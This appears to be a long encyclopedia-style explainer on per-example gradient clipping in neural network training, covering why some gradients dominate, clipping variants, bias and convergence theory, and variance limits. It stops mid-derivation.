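# Per-example gradient clipping: capping how much one training example can move a model

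## How a few examples can dominate a training step

Per-example gradient clipping modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The procedure processes training examples in batches, and each example contributes a vector, its gradient, to the network's update. Per-example clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed threshold, then averages all the gradients in the batch. This limits how much one example can contribute to one step. Its main use so far has been in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single record in its data. Researchers have also tried it in ordinary training and on data with wrong, poisoned or easily memorised examples.

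### Loss, gradient and batch

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the network's output on an example is close to the desired one and large when it is far off. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class or the next token (a word or a piece of one). The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets how far they move.

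Computing the gradient over a whole data set at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch each time. Roulet and Agarwala (2025), in *Per-example Gradients*, set out the usual loop: fetch B examples, compute their mean loss, differentiate that mean with respect to the parameters, and hand the result to an optimiser that updates them. With θ for the parameters, the plainest optimiser does this:

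θ ← θ − η·ḡ, where ḡ = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B)/B

Here g_i is the per-example gradient, the gradient of the loss on example i alone. The batch loss is the mean of the per-example losses, so its gradient ḡ is the mean of the per-example gradients. It estimates the true gradient, which is the average over all the data from which the batch came. Optimisers such as Adam process ḡ further before updating the parameters, but they normally receive only ḡ.

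Example i alone moves the parameters a distance of η‖g_i‖/B, where ‖g_i‖ is the Euclidean norm (length) of its gradient. Since the learning rate η and batch size B are the same for every example in the batch, this distance is proportional to the gradient's norm. In a batch of 64 where 63 gradients have norm 1 and the last has norm 100, the last contributes more to the step than the other 63 combined, even if those 63 all point the same way. Usually they point in different directions and partly cancel, which makes the imbalance worse.

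A standard training run does not show when a few examples dominate a step. Gradient software works backwards through the network and generally leaves the averaging over the batch to the end, without storing the individual gradients. Roulet and Agarwala point out that this saves memory but makes it impossible to see how the per-example gradients are distributed.

### Why some gradients are longer than others

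The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model predicts ⟨x, θ⟩, the inner product of an input x with the parameters, and the loss is half the squared difference from a target y. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to analyse clipping. The gradient for one example is (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)·x, the error times the input, so its norm is the size of the error times the length of the input. An example can therefore have a large gradient because the prediction is badly off, because the input is extreme, or both. A wrong target can also make the error large, even when the model is good.

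With cross-entropy, one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer plays the role of the error. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) derived this for single tokens in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, which studies reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own outputs according to a reward. They assumed that each layer stretches small changes by a factor between fixed limits. Under that assumption, the gradient of a token of probability π with respect to any layer's activations has a norm between two multiples of 1 − π. In measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the norm of the gradient for all the parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π. Other things equal, a token at 99% probability produces a gradient about a fiftieth as large as a token at 50%.

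The same team then updated the model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25. The resulting shifts in probability, across all tokens, closely matched those of a full update. Tokens above 0.75 moved more in this experiment, which excluded them, than in a second one that trained only on them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gradient from tokens below 0.2 had 409% of the full gradient's norm, compared with 50% for tokens above 0.8. A subset's gradient can have a larger norm than the full gradient because gradients dilute and cancel one another in the full average. In language modelling, an example is normally a whole sequence rather than a single token, so some of this unevenness averages out within the sequence before any per-example cap applies.

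Rare inputs tend to have large gradients for the same reason, since a model trained on few similar cases usually gives the right answer a low probability. Wrong labels should produce even larger gradients, because a confident model gives the labelled answer a probability close to zero, which puts 1 − π close to its maximum. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) comes closest to measuring this directly. It trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. Each example had labels from 100 people. Examples on which the annotators split heavily produced gradients about 3.9 times as large as those on which at least about 80% of them agreed. A disputed label is not necessarily wrong, so this is only suggestive evidence about mislabelling.

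In fine-tuning, where the loss is usually averaged over the tokens of the response, short responses tend to have larger gradients than long ones. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 instruction-following examples and found a consistent negative correlation between an example's gradient norm and its number of label tokens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes the effect to tokens at certain positions that have very high loss, since a short response has few other tokens to bring down the average. The bias is strong enough that methods ranking samples by raw gradient put very short responses at the top. A loss summed over tokens would not be averaged down this way, so the relation between length and gradient norm depends partly on the choice to average.

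Corrupted inputs are a known problem in large training runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, found that batches where the gradient norm suddenly spiked often contained long runs of the same few tokens repeated. Leaving these sequences out of the loss removed many of the spikes, but not all. The same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or under one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. An example's gradient norm depends on the model's state at that point in training as well as on the example, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

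### How uneven the norms are

The gradient noise scale is one summary of this unevenness. It is the variance of the per-example gradient, s² (summed over all parameters), divided by the squared norm of the true gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded it over more than 400 training runs. It was in the hundreds of images for diffusion models, which generate pictures, and reached tens of thousands of images for ResNet classifiers and about a million tokens for GPT-style language models. The square root of this ratio gives the typical distance between a single-example gradient and the true gradient, as a multiple of the true gradient's length. For images, a ratio of 400 gives a distance of about 20 times that length, and a ratio of 10,000 gives 100 times. Most of what a single example contributes therefore cancels against the others. However, the ratio doesn't distinguish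 a batch of uniformly noisy examples from one with a few enormous outliers, a difference that matters a great deal for clipping.

Theorists model these outliers with heavy-tailed gradients, whose norms are occasionally so large that their variance is very large or infinite. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) make a typical assumption, requiring only that E‖g‖^p ≤ G^p for some constant G and some p greater than 1 and at most 2, where E is the average over the data. The variance is finite at p = 2 but can be infinite when p is smaller, and averaging then reduces error more slowly. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many examples when the variance is finite, but about eight times as many when the tail index (the order at which moments stop being finite) is 1.5.

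That value is plausible. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter language model with the Pythia architecture from scratch and found gradient noise consistent with an index of about 1.5. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also found heavy tails in a small GPT model, with noise that grew in proportion to the gradient, but it sampled whole mini-batches rather than single examples. Heavy tails may not be universal. Marshall and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which a Gaussian distribution, which has thin tails, fitted the gradient noise of a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs well, while the language model BERT needed a heavy-tailed distribution. Infinite variance is an idealisation, because gradients computed from a finite data set at fixed parameters always have finite variance.

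Fewer studies directly count long per-example gradients. Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a data set of small pictures in 100 classes, using batches of 64 and a per-example threshold of 45. The mean norm stayed below 45 throughout, but once training had settled, about 11 of the 64 examples in each batch had gradient norms above the threshold. In a separate run, they capped the batch gradient instead, at a lower threshold of 15, and that cap took effect only about once per pass through the data.

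*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that kept learning from unlabelled, corrupted photographs after deployment. Each figure below comes from a separate run, also with batches of 64.

| Threshold | Examples with a longer gradient | Batches with a longer average gradient |
|---|---|---|
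| 1 | 100% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 21.0% | 1.5% |

Only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers were trained, so the absolute numbers would not carry over to full training, but the pattern matches AlexNet's. A sizeable minority of examples have gradients several times longer than the rest, and the norm of the batch average barely reflects them.

### The cap and its relatives

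Per-example clipping replaces each g_i by

min(1, C/‖g_i‖)·g_i

and then averages. C is the threshold. A gradient no longer than C passes through unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C. In plain stochastic gradient descent, one example can then move the parameters by at most ηC/B in a step.

The documentation of Optax, an optimiser library for the JAX framework, includes a worked case with four examples, whose gradients are (0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 4), (4, 0, 3) and (3, 4, 0). The last three each have norm 5, and the four sum to (7, 7, 7). With a clipping threshold of C = 1.25, Optax's clipping function multiplies each of the three by a quarter and returns their sum (1.75, 1.75, 1.75) and the number of clipped examples, which is three. It leaves the user to divide the sum by the batch size B. The clipped sum has the same direction as the original only because the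 three norms are equal.

Several related operations go by similar names.

| Method | Operation | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example clipping | Cap each g_i at norm C, then average | The pull of each example |
| Batch clipping | Average, then cap the average at norm C | The length of the whole step |
| Micro-batch clipping | Average small groups, cap each group's average, then average the groups | The pull of each group |
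| Per-example normalisation | Rescale every g_i to about the same norm, then average | Differences in pull between examples |
| Coordinate-wise clipping | Cut every entry of a gradient to between −C and C | The pull on each single parameter |

Language models are usually trained with batch clipping, which doesn't stop a few examples from dominating a batch. In the batch with one norm of 100 and 63 norms of 1, it shrinks all 64 contributions by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Li and colleagues say of their own experiments that one extreme gradient can still set the direction of a batch-clipped update. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) explains that capping a single vector only rescales it, whereas capping the examples separately changes their relative weights and so can change the direction of the average.

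Micro-batch clipping caps the average gradient of each small group of examples. According to *Revisit Micro-batch Clipping* (Wang, 2024), it began as a way to save memory in private training, because the computer need not hold every per-example gradient at once. When each group consists of the examples on one processor, the method is called per-core clipping. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) used it on speech-recognition models with four examples per processor. This added negligible overhead because each processor already holds its group's average gradient. The method limits individual examples less tightly than per-example clipping, since an outlier still dominates its group's average, and capping that average also shrinks the contributions of the other examples in the group.

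Clipping becomes normalisation when C is smaller than every gradient norm in the batch. Each gradient is then scaled to length C, so C only rescales the learning rate. Privacy researchers call this automatic clipping. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) gives a common form, g_i/(‖g_i‖ + r), where the small constant r keeps a nearly zero gradient from being scaled up to full length. Unlike capping, normalisation strengthens short gradients relative to long ones even when no gradient is extreme. Coordinate-wise clipping is looser than its threshold suggests, because in a model with d parameters, a gradient whose entries are all at the limit C has norm C√d.

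### Origins

Statisticians were limiting the influence of single observations before the idea was used in neural networks. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed estimators in which an observation's influence grows with its distance from the rest of the data only up to a limit. In regression, the gradient for one observation is its error times its input. Huber's approach caps only the error, so an extreme input can still have a large effect on the fit. Later "bounded-influence" estimators limited the product of the two, as per-example clipping does.

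Clipping came into deep learning for a different reason, to control exploding gradients in recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one element at a time with the same weights, so computing their gradient means multiplying many similar factors, and the result can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Marshall and colleagues credit the remedy to Tomas Mikolov in 2012 and to Razvan Pascanu and colleagues in 2013. Mikolov clipped each coordinate of the batch gradient, and Pascanu's group capped that gradient's norm.

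In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues clipped each example's gradient before averaging, instead of clipping the average, in DP-SGD, their method of training with differential privacy. Their privacy proof needed a bound on each example's influence, which clipping the average does not provide. According to *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026), clipping after averaging is usually enough for other purposes. Nobile and Grohs disagree, and say per-example clipping was long confined to privacy research because of the computation it requires.

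## How the cap changes the direction of the update

Suppose a model has two parameters, and three examples in a batch of four have the gradient (1, 0) while the fourth has (0, 10). The mean gradient is (0.75, 2.5), which points 73° from the first axis, so the fourth example largely determines the step's direction. Per-example clipping with C = 1 leaves the three short gradients as they are and cuts the long one to (0, 1). The mean is then (0.75, 0.25), only 18° from the first axis. Batch clipping with the same threshold would shrink the original mean from length 2.6 to length 1 without changing its direction.

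The size of the turn depends on the threshold C. The clipped mean points at 59° when C = 5 and at 18° when C = 1. It stays at 18° for every smaller threshold because the cap then cuts all four gradients to the same length.

If the fourth example is mislabeled, the clipped step is probably closer to what clean data would give. If it is a rare but genuine case, the clipped step gives it too little weight. Either way, clipping introduces a bias, which is the difference between the expected clipped gradient and the true gradient. The mean gradient of a random unclipped batch may also be far from the true gradient, but those errors average out over many batches, whereas the clipping bias remains even with larger batches or smaller steps.

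### Where clipped training comes to rest

The bias appears in a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose the data are 0, 0 and 3, and the loss on a data point a is ½(θ − a)², so its gradient is θ − a. Ordinary training settles at the mean, θ = 1, where the three gradients are 1, 1 and −2 and sum to zero. A cap of C = 0.5 changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, whose average is 1/6, so clipped training started at the mean moves away from it. It settles at θ = 0.25, where the first two gradients are 0.25 each and the cap reduces the third from −2.75 to −0.5, so the sum is zero.

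When θ is between 0.25 and 1, the clipped update moves it in the opposite direction from the unclipped one. At θ = 0.6, for example, the raw gradients average −0.4 and would push θ up towards the mean, while the clipped gradients average 1/6 and push it down. According to *Stability and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Clipping* (2021), the expected clipped gradient in stochastic problems generally may point in a completely different direction from the true gradient.

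For any threshold C up to 2, clipped training on these data settles at C/2, which approaches 0, the median of the data, as C shrinks towards zero. The bias at the resting point vanishes once C reaches 2, because the longest gradient at the mean has length 2 and is no longer shortened. A threshold of 2 still shortens gradients when θ is far from the data. At θ = 10 the gradients are 10, 10 and 7, and the cap reduces each of them to 2, which slows training but doesn't change its direction.

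These resting points are the minima of the Huber loss, a standard loss in robust statistics. If r = θ − a is the error, the Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| is at most C, and C|r| − C²/2 when |r| is larger. Its slope is r up to the threshold and C or −C beyond it, which equals the clipped gradient. Clipping therefore replaces the original loss with the Huber loss, which training minimises correctly.

### Which models have a substitute loss

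*When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) identifies two important cases in which clipped gradients are the gradients of a Huber loss. One is the example above with vectors in place of numbers. The other is least-squares regression, where the gradient is the error times the input x. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) also explains that in this case the loss on an example changes from a parabola to a straight line once its error exceeds C/‖x‖, so longer inputs have smaller cut-offs.

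Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*. It covers every convex loss that depends on the parameters only through the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, including two-class logistic regression. The substitute loss follows the original until the magnitude of its slope in ⟨x, θ⟩ reaches C/‖x‖, then continues as a straight line. A convex function's slope never decreases as its input increases, and capping the slope's magnitude preserves this property. The substitute is therefore also convex, and clipped training moves toward its minimum for any threshold C.

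That minimum can be a bad one for the original loss. Song and colleagues built a logistic regression problem in which no gradient is longer than 1. With a threshold below 1/4, the model's excess loss stays above a fixed amount no matter how much data it trains on, whereas the excess shrinks in proportion to the number of examples when the threshold is 1.

Deep networks have no such substitute. The equivalence fails even for softmax regression, the standard linear classifier, with three or more classes. Song and colleagues proved that in any region where clipping is active, no reasonably smooth function has the clipped gradients as its gradient. Clipping each class's part of the gradient separately doesn't fix this.

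Clipping a gradient multiplies it by C/‖g_i‖. The result can be the gradient of another function only if this factor is constant, at least locally, along each set of parameters with the same loss. In softmax regression, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the gradient norm also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.2 and a single wrong class has the other 0.8, the gradient norm is 1.13‖x‖. If two wrong classes have 0.4 each, the loss is the same but the norm is 0.98‖x‖. With only two classes, the single wrong class has all the remaining probability, so this problem can't arise.

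The same team extended the conclusion to neural networks with the usual activation functions. They allowed that clipped training of such a network may still minimise the original loss well in practice, but nobody can justify it on the grounds that it minimises a robust loss.

### Why symmetric gradients keep training on course

Without a substitute loss, theorists have to study the clipped gradients directly. In *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) asked when clipped training still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero. Earlier analyses had linked the bias to the share of examples over the threshold, which implied that a small threshold should ruin training. In practice, private training often worked well with a small threshold, which Chen, Wu and Hong explained by symmetry in the distribution of gradients.

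If ∇L is the true gradient, the gradient of a random example is ∇L + ξ, where ξ is the noise from drawing that example. The noise is symmetric if ξ and −ξ are equally likely. The proof pairs each gradient ∇L + ξ with its mirror image ∇L − ξ. Before clipping, the two average to ∇L. One of them may point backwards, against ∇L, but it is then the shorter of the pair, and its cosine with ∇L is no larger in absolute value than its partner's. If the cap cuts both to length C, the forward gradient's component along ∇L is therefore at least as large as the backward gradient's component against it. If the cap cuts only the longer one, the backward component is smaller still. The average of a pair therefore never points against ∇L after clipping.

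Some pairs also make definite progress. When ‖∇L‖ is at most ¾C and the noise is shorter than C/4, the cap touches neither gradient, and the pair contributes all of ∇L. This gives the theorem:

E⟨∇L, clipped gradient⟩ ≥ ‖∇L‖² · P(‖ξ‖ < C/4)

When the true gradient is longer, the right-hand side has ¾C‖∇L‖ instead of ‖∇L‖². As long as the probability stays above some fixed positive value, training with a small enough learning rate drives the true gradient towards zero.

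This result is weaker than it may sound, because an update can move downhill without closely following the true gradient. Let ∇L be (1, 1) and let the noise be (0, 10) or (0, −10) with equal probability. With C = 1, the expected clipped gradient is about (0.10, 0.00), which is 44° from the true gradient because the cap almost eliminates the second coordinate, where the noise is.

When the noise is lopsided, training can go wrong as it did on 0, 0 and 3. Chen and colleagues used the data −3, −3 and 9, whose mean is 1, with a threshold of 1. At the mean, the clipped gradients average 1/3, so training moves away from it. The clipped gradients cancel at θ = −2.5, where the unclipped gradients still average −3.5.

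The paper's other example has two data points, −3 and 3, again with C = 1. Anywhere between −2 and 2, one clipped gradient is 1 and the other is −1, so they cancel and training stalls wherever it enters that range. The noise here is perfectly symmetric, which keeps the updates from systematically pointing the wrong way but doesn't prevent stalling. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees no progress because the noise always has length 3 and so never falls below C/4.

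Asymmetric noise isn't always harmful. If it is skewed towards the true gradient, clipped training makes more progress than symmetric noise guarantees. Chen and colleagues also described a mixture of gradients that might arise late in training, when the model already classifies most examples well. The gradients of those examples scatter evenly around zero and cancel, with or without clipping. The gradients of the remaining examples scatter around a common direction and provide the useful part of the update.

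To examine how real gradients are distributed, the team trained small convolutional networks with DP-SGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), using a clipping threshold of 1. They projected the per-example gradients onto random planes. The projected points were lopsided before training and became increasingly symmetric during training. The cosines of the angles between individual gradients and the true gradient were also spread roughly evenly around zero.

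This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look like a bell curve whatever the shape of the original data, so they can hide asymmetry, although they did show it before training. The networks were also small. The team noted that a threshold of about 10 had worked best in earlier work on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and took this as a hint that gradients in other models may be less symmetric.

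They also proposed making the gradient noise more symmetric by adding Gaussian noise of scale k to each gradient before clipping. This reduces the bias to the order of s²/k², where s² is the variance of the per-example gradient. On both of their examples, and on a ten-dimensional problem with three uneven clusters, DP-SGD settled away from the optimum without the extra noise and converged with it. The added noise makes training noisier and may slow it down. It provides no privacy by itself, so private training still needs its usual noise after clipping.

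### How large the bias can get

Real gradients may not be symmetric, so it helps to know the worst case. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked it out assuming only that the loss is reasonably smooth and that the per-example gradients have variance at most s². With small enough steps, clipped training reaches a point where the norm of the true gradient is of order

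min(s, s²/C)

and no better guarantee is possible under these assumptions, apart from constant factors. If every example had the same gradient, s would be zero and this floor would disappear. Clipping would then change only the length of each step, which can delay training but can't prevent it from converging.

The examples that prove the floor unavoidable resemble the example of 0, 0 and 3. For a threshold C of at least 2s, nearly all the data is at one point and a fraction of roughly s²/(4C²) is at a distance of 2C from it, which makes the variance s². Near the main cluster, the outliers have gradients of length about 2C, and the cap removes about half of each. This reduces the average pull by about C times the fraction of outliers, or s²/(4C). Koloskova and colleagues proved that the true gradient at the resting point is at least s²/(6C). For thresholds below 2s, they placed about 7% of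 the data at a distance of 4s and showed that the true gradient at the resting point is at least s/12.

The proof that the bias gets no worse also treats small and large thresholds separately. For thresholds up to 4s, the floor is of order s, so the proof only needs to show that training makes progress whenever the true gradient is longer than 6s. The noise is then usually much shorter than the true gradient, so most per-example gradients point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. The rare exceptions can't outweigh them, because the cap limits each one to length C.

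When the threshold C is above 4s, the proof uses the fact that clipping moves a vector to the nearest point of a ball of radius C, which never increases the distance between two vectors. Before clipping, an example's gradient is on average at most s from the true gradient, so the same bound holds after both are clipped. If the true gradient is longer than C/2, its clipped version is longer than 2s, so an average error of at most s can't cancel it.

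If the true gradient is shorter than C/2, we can bound the bias more tightly. An example's gradient can then exceed C only if its noise is longer than C/2, which is rare. The cap removes at most the length of the noise, so the bias is at most the average of ‖ξ‖ over all examples, with ‖ξ‖ counted as zero outside those rare cases. Since 2‖ξ‖/C is greater than 1 in the rare cases, this average is at most E[2‖ξ‖²/C] = 2s²/C.

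*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) extends this bound to heavy-tailed noise. If the p-th moment of the noise, E‖ξ‖^p, is at most M^p for some p between 1 and 2, the bias is at most 2M^p/C^(p−1). Doubling the threshold halves the bound when p = 2, but halving it when p = 1.5 requires a fourfold increase. Nobile and Grohs used this dependence on C in their method by giving the k-th example in a batch a threshold proportional to k^(1/p), so that the average bias shrinks as the batch grows.

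With a fixed threshold, the batch size does not affect the bias. Averaging more clipped gradients gives a less noisy estimate of the same biased vector. When Koloskova and colleagues extended their analysis to DP-SGD, larger batches reduced the sampling noise but did not lower the floor on the gradient norm. Their experiments, which used single random gradients, tested smaller learning rates on a 100-dimensional quadratic with skewed noise and on a logistic regression. Lowering the learning rate brought unclipped training closer to a zero gradient, but not clipped training.

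The gradient noise scales reported for image models put s at roughly 20 to 100 times the length of the true gradient, or even more. With a floor of order s, a threshold near or below s could therefore leave training stuck from the start in the worst case. Private training with small thresholds does make progress, so the worst case doesn't describe typical gradients well. The most likely explanation is something close to the symmetry that Chen's team observed, though nobody has confirmed it for large models.

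### Models that can fit every example

The bias can also be avoided when the model has enough parameters to fit all of its training data, because at a perfect fit every per-example gradient is zero and there is nothing to clip. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026) used this to prove convergence in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*. They assumed that E‖g_i‖² is at most ρ‖∇L‖² for some constant ρ, so that the individual gradients vanish wherever the true gradient does. Under this assumption, clipped training with batches of at least 72(ρ − 1) examples has no error floor and converges at nearly the rate of training with exact gradients.

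However, their algorithm uses batch clipping, and the proof depends on averaging the gradients before capping. With so many examples in a batch, the noise in the average is typically at most 12% of the length of the true gradient. The average therefore already points in almost the right direction, and capping it only changes its length. Per-example clipping caps each gradient before averaging, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

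The theorem also requires large batches. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate of ρ peaked at 106, and the team chose a batch size of 128 because it exceeded that number. The theorem would have required about 7,600. Training still went well, so the constant 72 is probably larger than necessary. But ρ − 1 can't be smaller than the gradient noise scale, which reached tens of thousands of images for the ResNet classifiers in *OpenGNS*. At a noise scale of 10,000, the theorem would require batches of at least 720,000 images.

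Part of the idea carries over to per-example clipping. Under the same assumption, s² is at most (ρ − 1)‖∇L‖², so the bound of 2s²/C on the bias becomes 2(ρ − 1)‖∇L‖²/C. This bound shrinks with the square of the true gradient's norm, so the bias is negligible at any batch size when the model is close enough to a perfect fit. With ρ = 106, the bias is less than half the size of the true gradient whenever ‖∇L‖ is below C/420.

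Farther from a perfect fit, whether clipping changes where training settles depends on the shape of the loss. If each example's loss is convex and one set of parameters minimises them all, no example's gradient step, taken alone, initially moves the model away from that point. Clipping only reweights these gradients, so clipped training can't settle anywhere else. No comparable argument is available for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Language models trained on roughly one pass through their data also don't come near a perfect fit.

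Lobanov and Koloskova found that clipping the average gradient still has an advantage when the model can't fit the data exactly. Clipping the average gives an error floor that falls as the batch grows, while the floor under per-example clipping stays the same.

### Very small thresholds

When the threshold C is smaller than every gradient norm in the batch, clipping normalises each example's gradient to length C, so every example has equal weight in the direction of the step. In plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η, the step is then ηC times the average of the unit vectors g_i/‖g_i‖. Only the product of η and C matters, so halving C and doubling η leaves the step unchanged.

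Bu, Wang and colleagues showed in *Automatic Clipping* (2022) that private training often operates close to this limit. With GPT-2 and a threshold of 0.1, the cap shortened every per-example gradient at every step. In several text-classification tasks it shortened 20 to 60% of them on average, so the limit was only a rough approximation. In DP-SGD the privacy noise is also proportional to C, so the product rule covers the whole noisy update. This explains why private training can look so sensitive to the threshold, because raising C also raises the step size. A ResNet-18 with 45% accuracy on ImageNet fell to 31% when C doubled and to 0.1% when C quadrupled.

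With Adam and similar optimisers, C cancels out if every gradient carries it as a common factor, because these methods divide each update by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. That leaves only the learning rate to tune, apart from an adjustment to some forms of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

When every gradient is clipped to the same length, training settles at something like a median. On the data 0, 0 and 3, the point where it settles approaches 0 as C shrinks. On −3 and 3, every point between the two is a median, which is why Chen's example stalls. Bu and colleagues called such a region a "lazy region" and found one in a simple logistic regression, where the clipped gradients of the two classes cancelled although the true gradient was not zero. They added a small constant r to the scaling, g_i/(‖g_i‖ + r), so that longer gradients count slightly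 more and no longer cancel exactly with shorter ones. They proved that with this change the true gradient goes to zero, provided the noise is symmetric.

They also argued for scaling every gradient to the same length. Among all scalings that keep each gradient's length at or below C, setting every length to exactly C gives the largest possible inner product with the unclipped sum, but only if every gradient has a non-negative inner product with that sum. The measurements by Chen and colleagues count against this condition. The cosines they recorded were spread evenly around zero, so about half the gradients had a negative inner product. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) found that examples with short gradients contributed little to the batch average on two small image data sets, so stretching those gradients to length C may mostly add noise.

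In the most detailed experimental study of the small-threshold limit, *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) fine-tuned language models with zeroth-order methods, which do not compute gradients. These methods measure the loss with all the parameters shifted slightly along a random direction u, then with them shifted the same distance the opposite way. For each example, comparing the two losses gives one number that approximates ⟨g_i, u⟩, the slope of its loss along u. The study's method clips this number to between −C and C, averages over the batch and uses the average to move the parameters along u.

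Averaged over random directions, the update is still a weighted sum of the true per-example gradients. The weight on g_i is the probability that its slope along u is between −C and C. For Gaussian directions, this is 2Φ(C/‖g_i‖) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gradient of length C gets a weight of 0.68, and one ten times as long gets 0.08. When C is small, the weight is close to 0.8·C/‖g_i‖, so every example contributes a vector of about the same length, as in ordinary per-example clipping.

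The product rule held closely when the team fine-tuned RoBERTa on four text-classification tasks over a grid of learning rates and thresholds. For every finite threshold, the best learning rate made ηC equal to 0.0005. However, among runs with this product, those with thresholds up to 100 moved away from the starting weights along one path, while those with thresholds of 500 or more followed another, as did the unclipped run.

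Clipped and unclipped runs also reached different solutions. On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a run with C = 10 ended with a loss of 0.70, against 0.45 without clipping. Yet thresholds from 5 to 100 gave test accuracies of about 83%, against 81% without clipping. Averaging the outputs of a clipped and an unclipped model improved accuracy, but averaging two clipped models with different thresholds did not, which suggests that the two clipped models had reached much the same solution. Gollapudi and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy mainly to the lower weight on mislabelled and ambiguous examples. Batch clipping, which doesn't change the examples' relative weights, produced almost no gain.

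Most of this did not carry over to ordinary gradients. On the same task, per-example clipping of true gradients worked well over a broad range of learning rates and thresholds, and the good settings did not strictly follow a line of constant ηC. Its best accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for batch clipping and 87.8% for no clipping, each from a single run. Even at C = 1, where the cap in effect normalised every gradient, accuracy reached at most 87.4%. The team attributed much of the benefit in the zeroth-order case to the cap also limiting the noise from the random direction, which allows far larger learning rates. Ordinary training does not have this noise.

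## What the cap guarantees about variance and influence

The cap biases the batch average, but it also limits how far one example can move that average and how much the average varies from batch to batch. Both limits hold for any data and any model because they require only that no clipped gradient is longer than C.

### Limits that hold for any data

Replacing one example in a batch of B, while the parameters and the other examples stay the same, swaps one clipped gradient for another. The two gradients differ most when both have length C and point in opposite directions, so the sum of the clipped gradients changes by at most 2C and their average by at most 2C/B. Removing a gradient without replacing it changes the sum by at most C. Privacy researchers call the largest possible change in the sum the sensitivity, which is C for removal and 2C for replacement.

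The variance of a random vector is its expected squared distance from its mean, which is never more than its expected squared length. A clipped gradient has length at most C, so its variance is at most C². Averaging the clipped gradients of B independently drawn examples divides the variance by B, so the variance of the average is at most C²/B. With C = 1 and B = 64, replacing one example moves the average by at most 1/32, and the root-mean-square distance between the average and its expected value is at most 1/8.

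These limits apply to a single step. Replacing an example also changes the parameters at the start of the next step, which changes the gradients of all the other examples. Two runs that differ in one example can therefore drift farther apart than that example's direct contributions alone would move them.

The cap gives little protection against several examples acting together. Replacing m examples can move the average by up to 2mC/B, which can matter even when m is small, because individual gradients largely cancel and leave an average much shorter than C. If 60 examples in a batch of 64 contribute a vector of length C/20 to the average, the other four can contribute C/16 in the opposite direction and reverse the step.

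Lower variance does not guarantee a better ratio of signal to noise. Suppose a model has one parameter, and 10% of the examples have a gradient of 10 while the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1. The mean is 1, all of it from the long gradients because the others cancel, and the standard deviation is 3.1. A cap of C = 1 cuts both the variance and the mean to a tenth of their original values, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.10.

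If the largest gradients carry mostly noise, the cap helps a great deal. When 98% of the gradients are 1, 1% are 101 and 1% are −99, a cap of 1 raises the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation from 0.07 to 4.9.

### Trading bias against variance

Choosing a good threshold requires some assumption about how common long gradients are. The usual one is the moment bound E‖g‖^p ≤ G^p, with p at most 2. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) uses it to bound both the bias and the variance of a clipped gradient.

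For the bias, only gradients longer than C matter. The cap removes ‖g‖ − C from each of them, which is less than ‖g‖. Since ‖g‖/C is greater than 1 for these gradients, so is (‖g‖/C)^(p−1), and multiplying ‖g‖ by it can only make it larger. The cap therefore removes at most ‖g‖^p/C^(p−1). Averaging over the data gives

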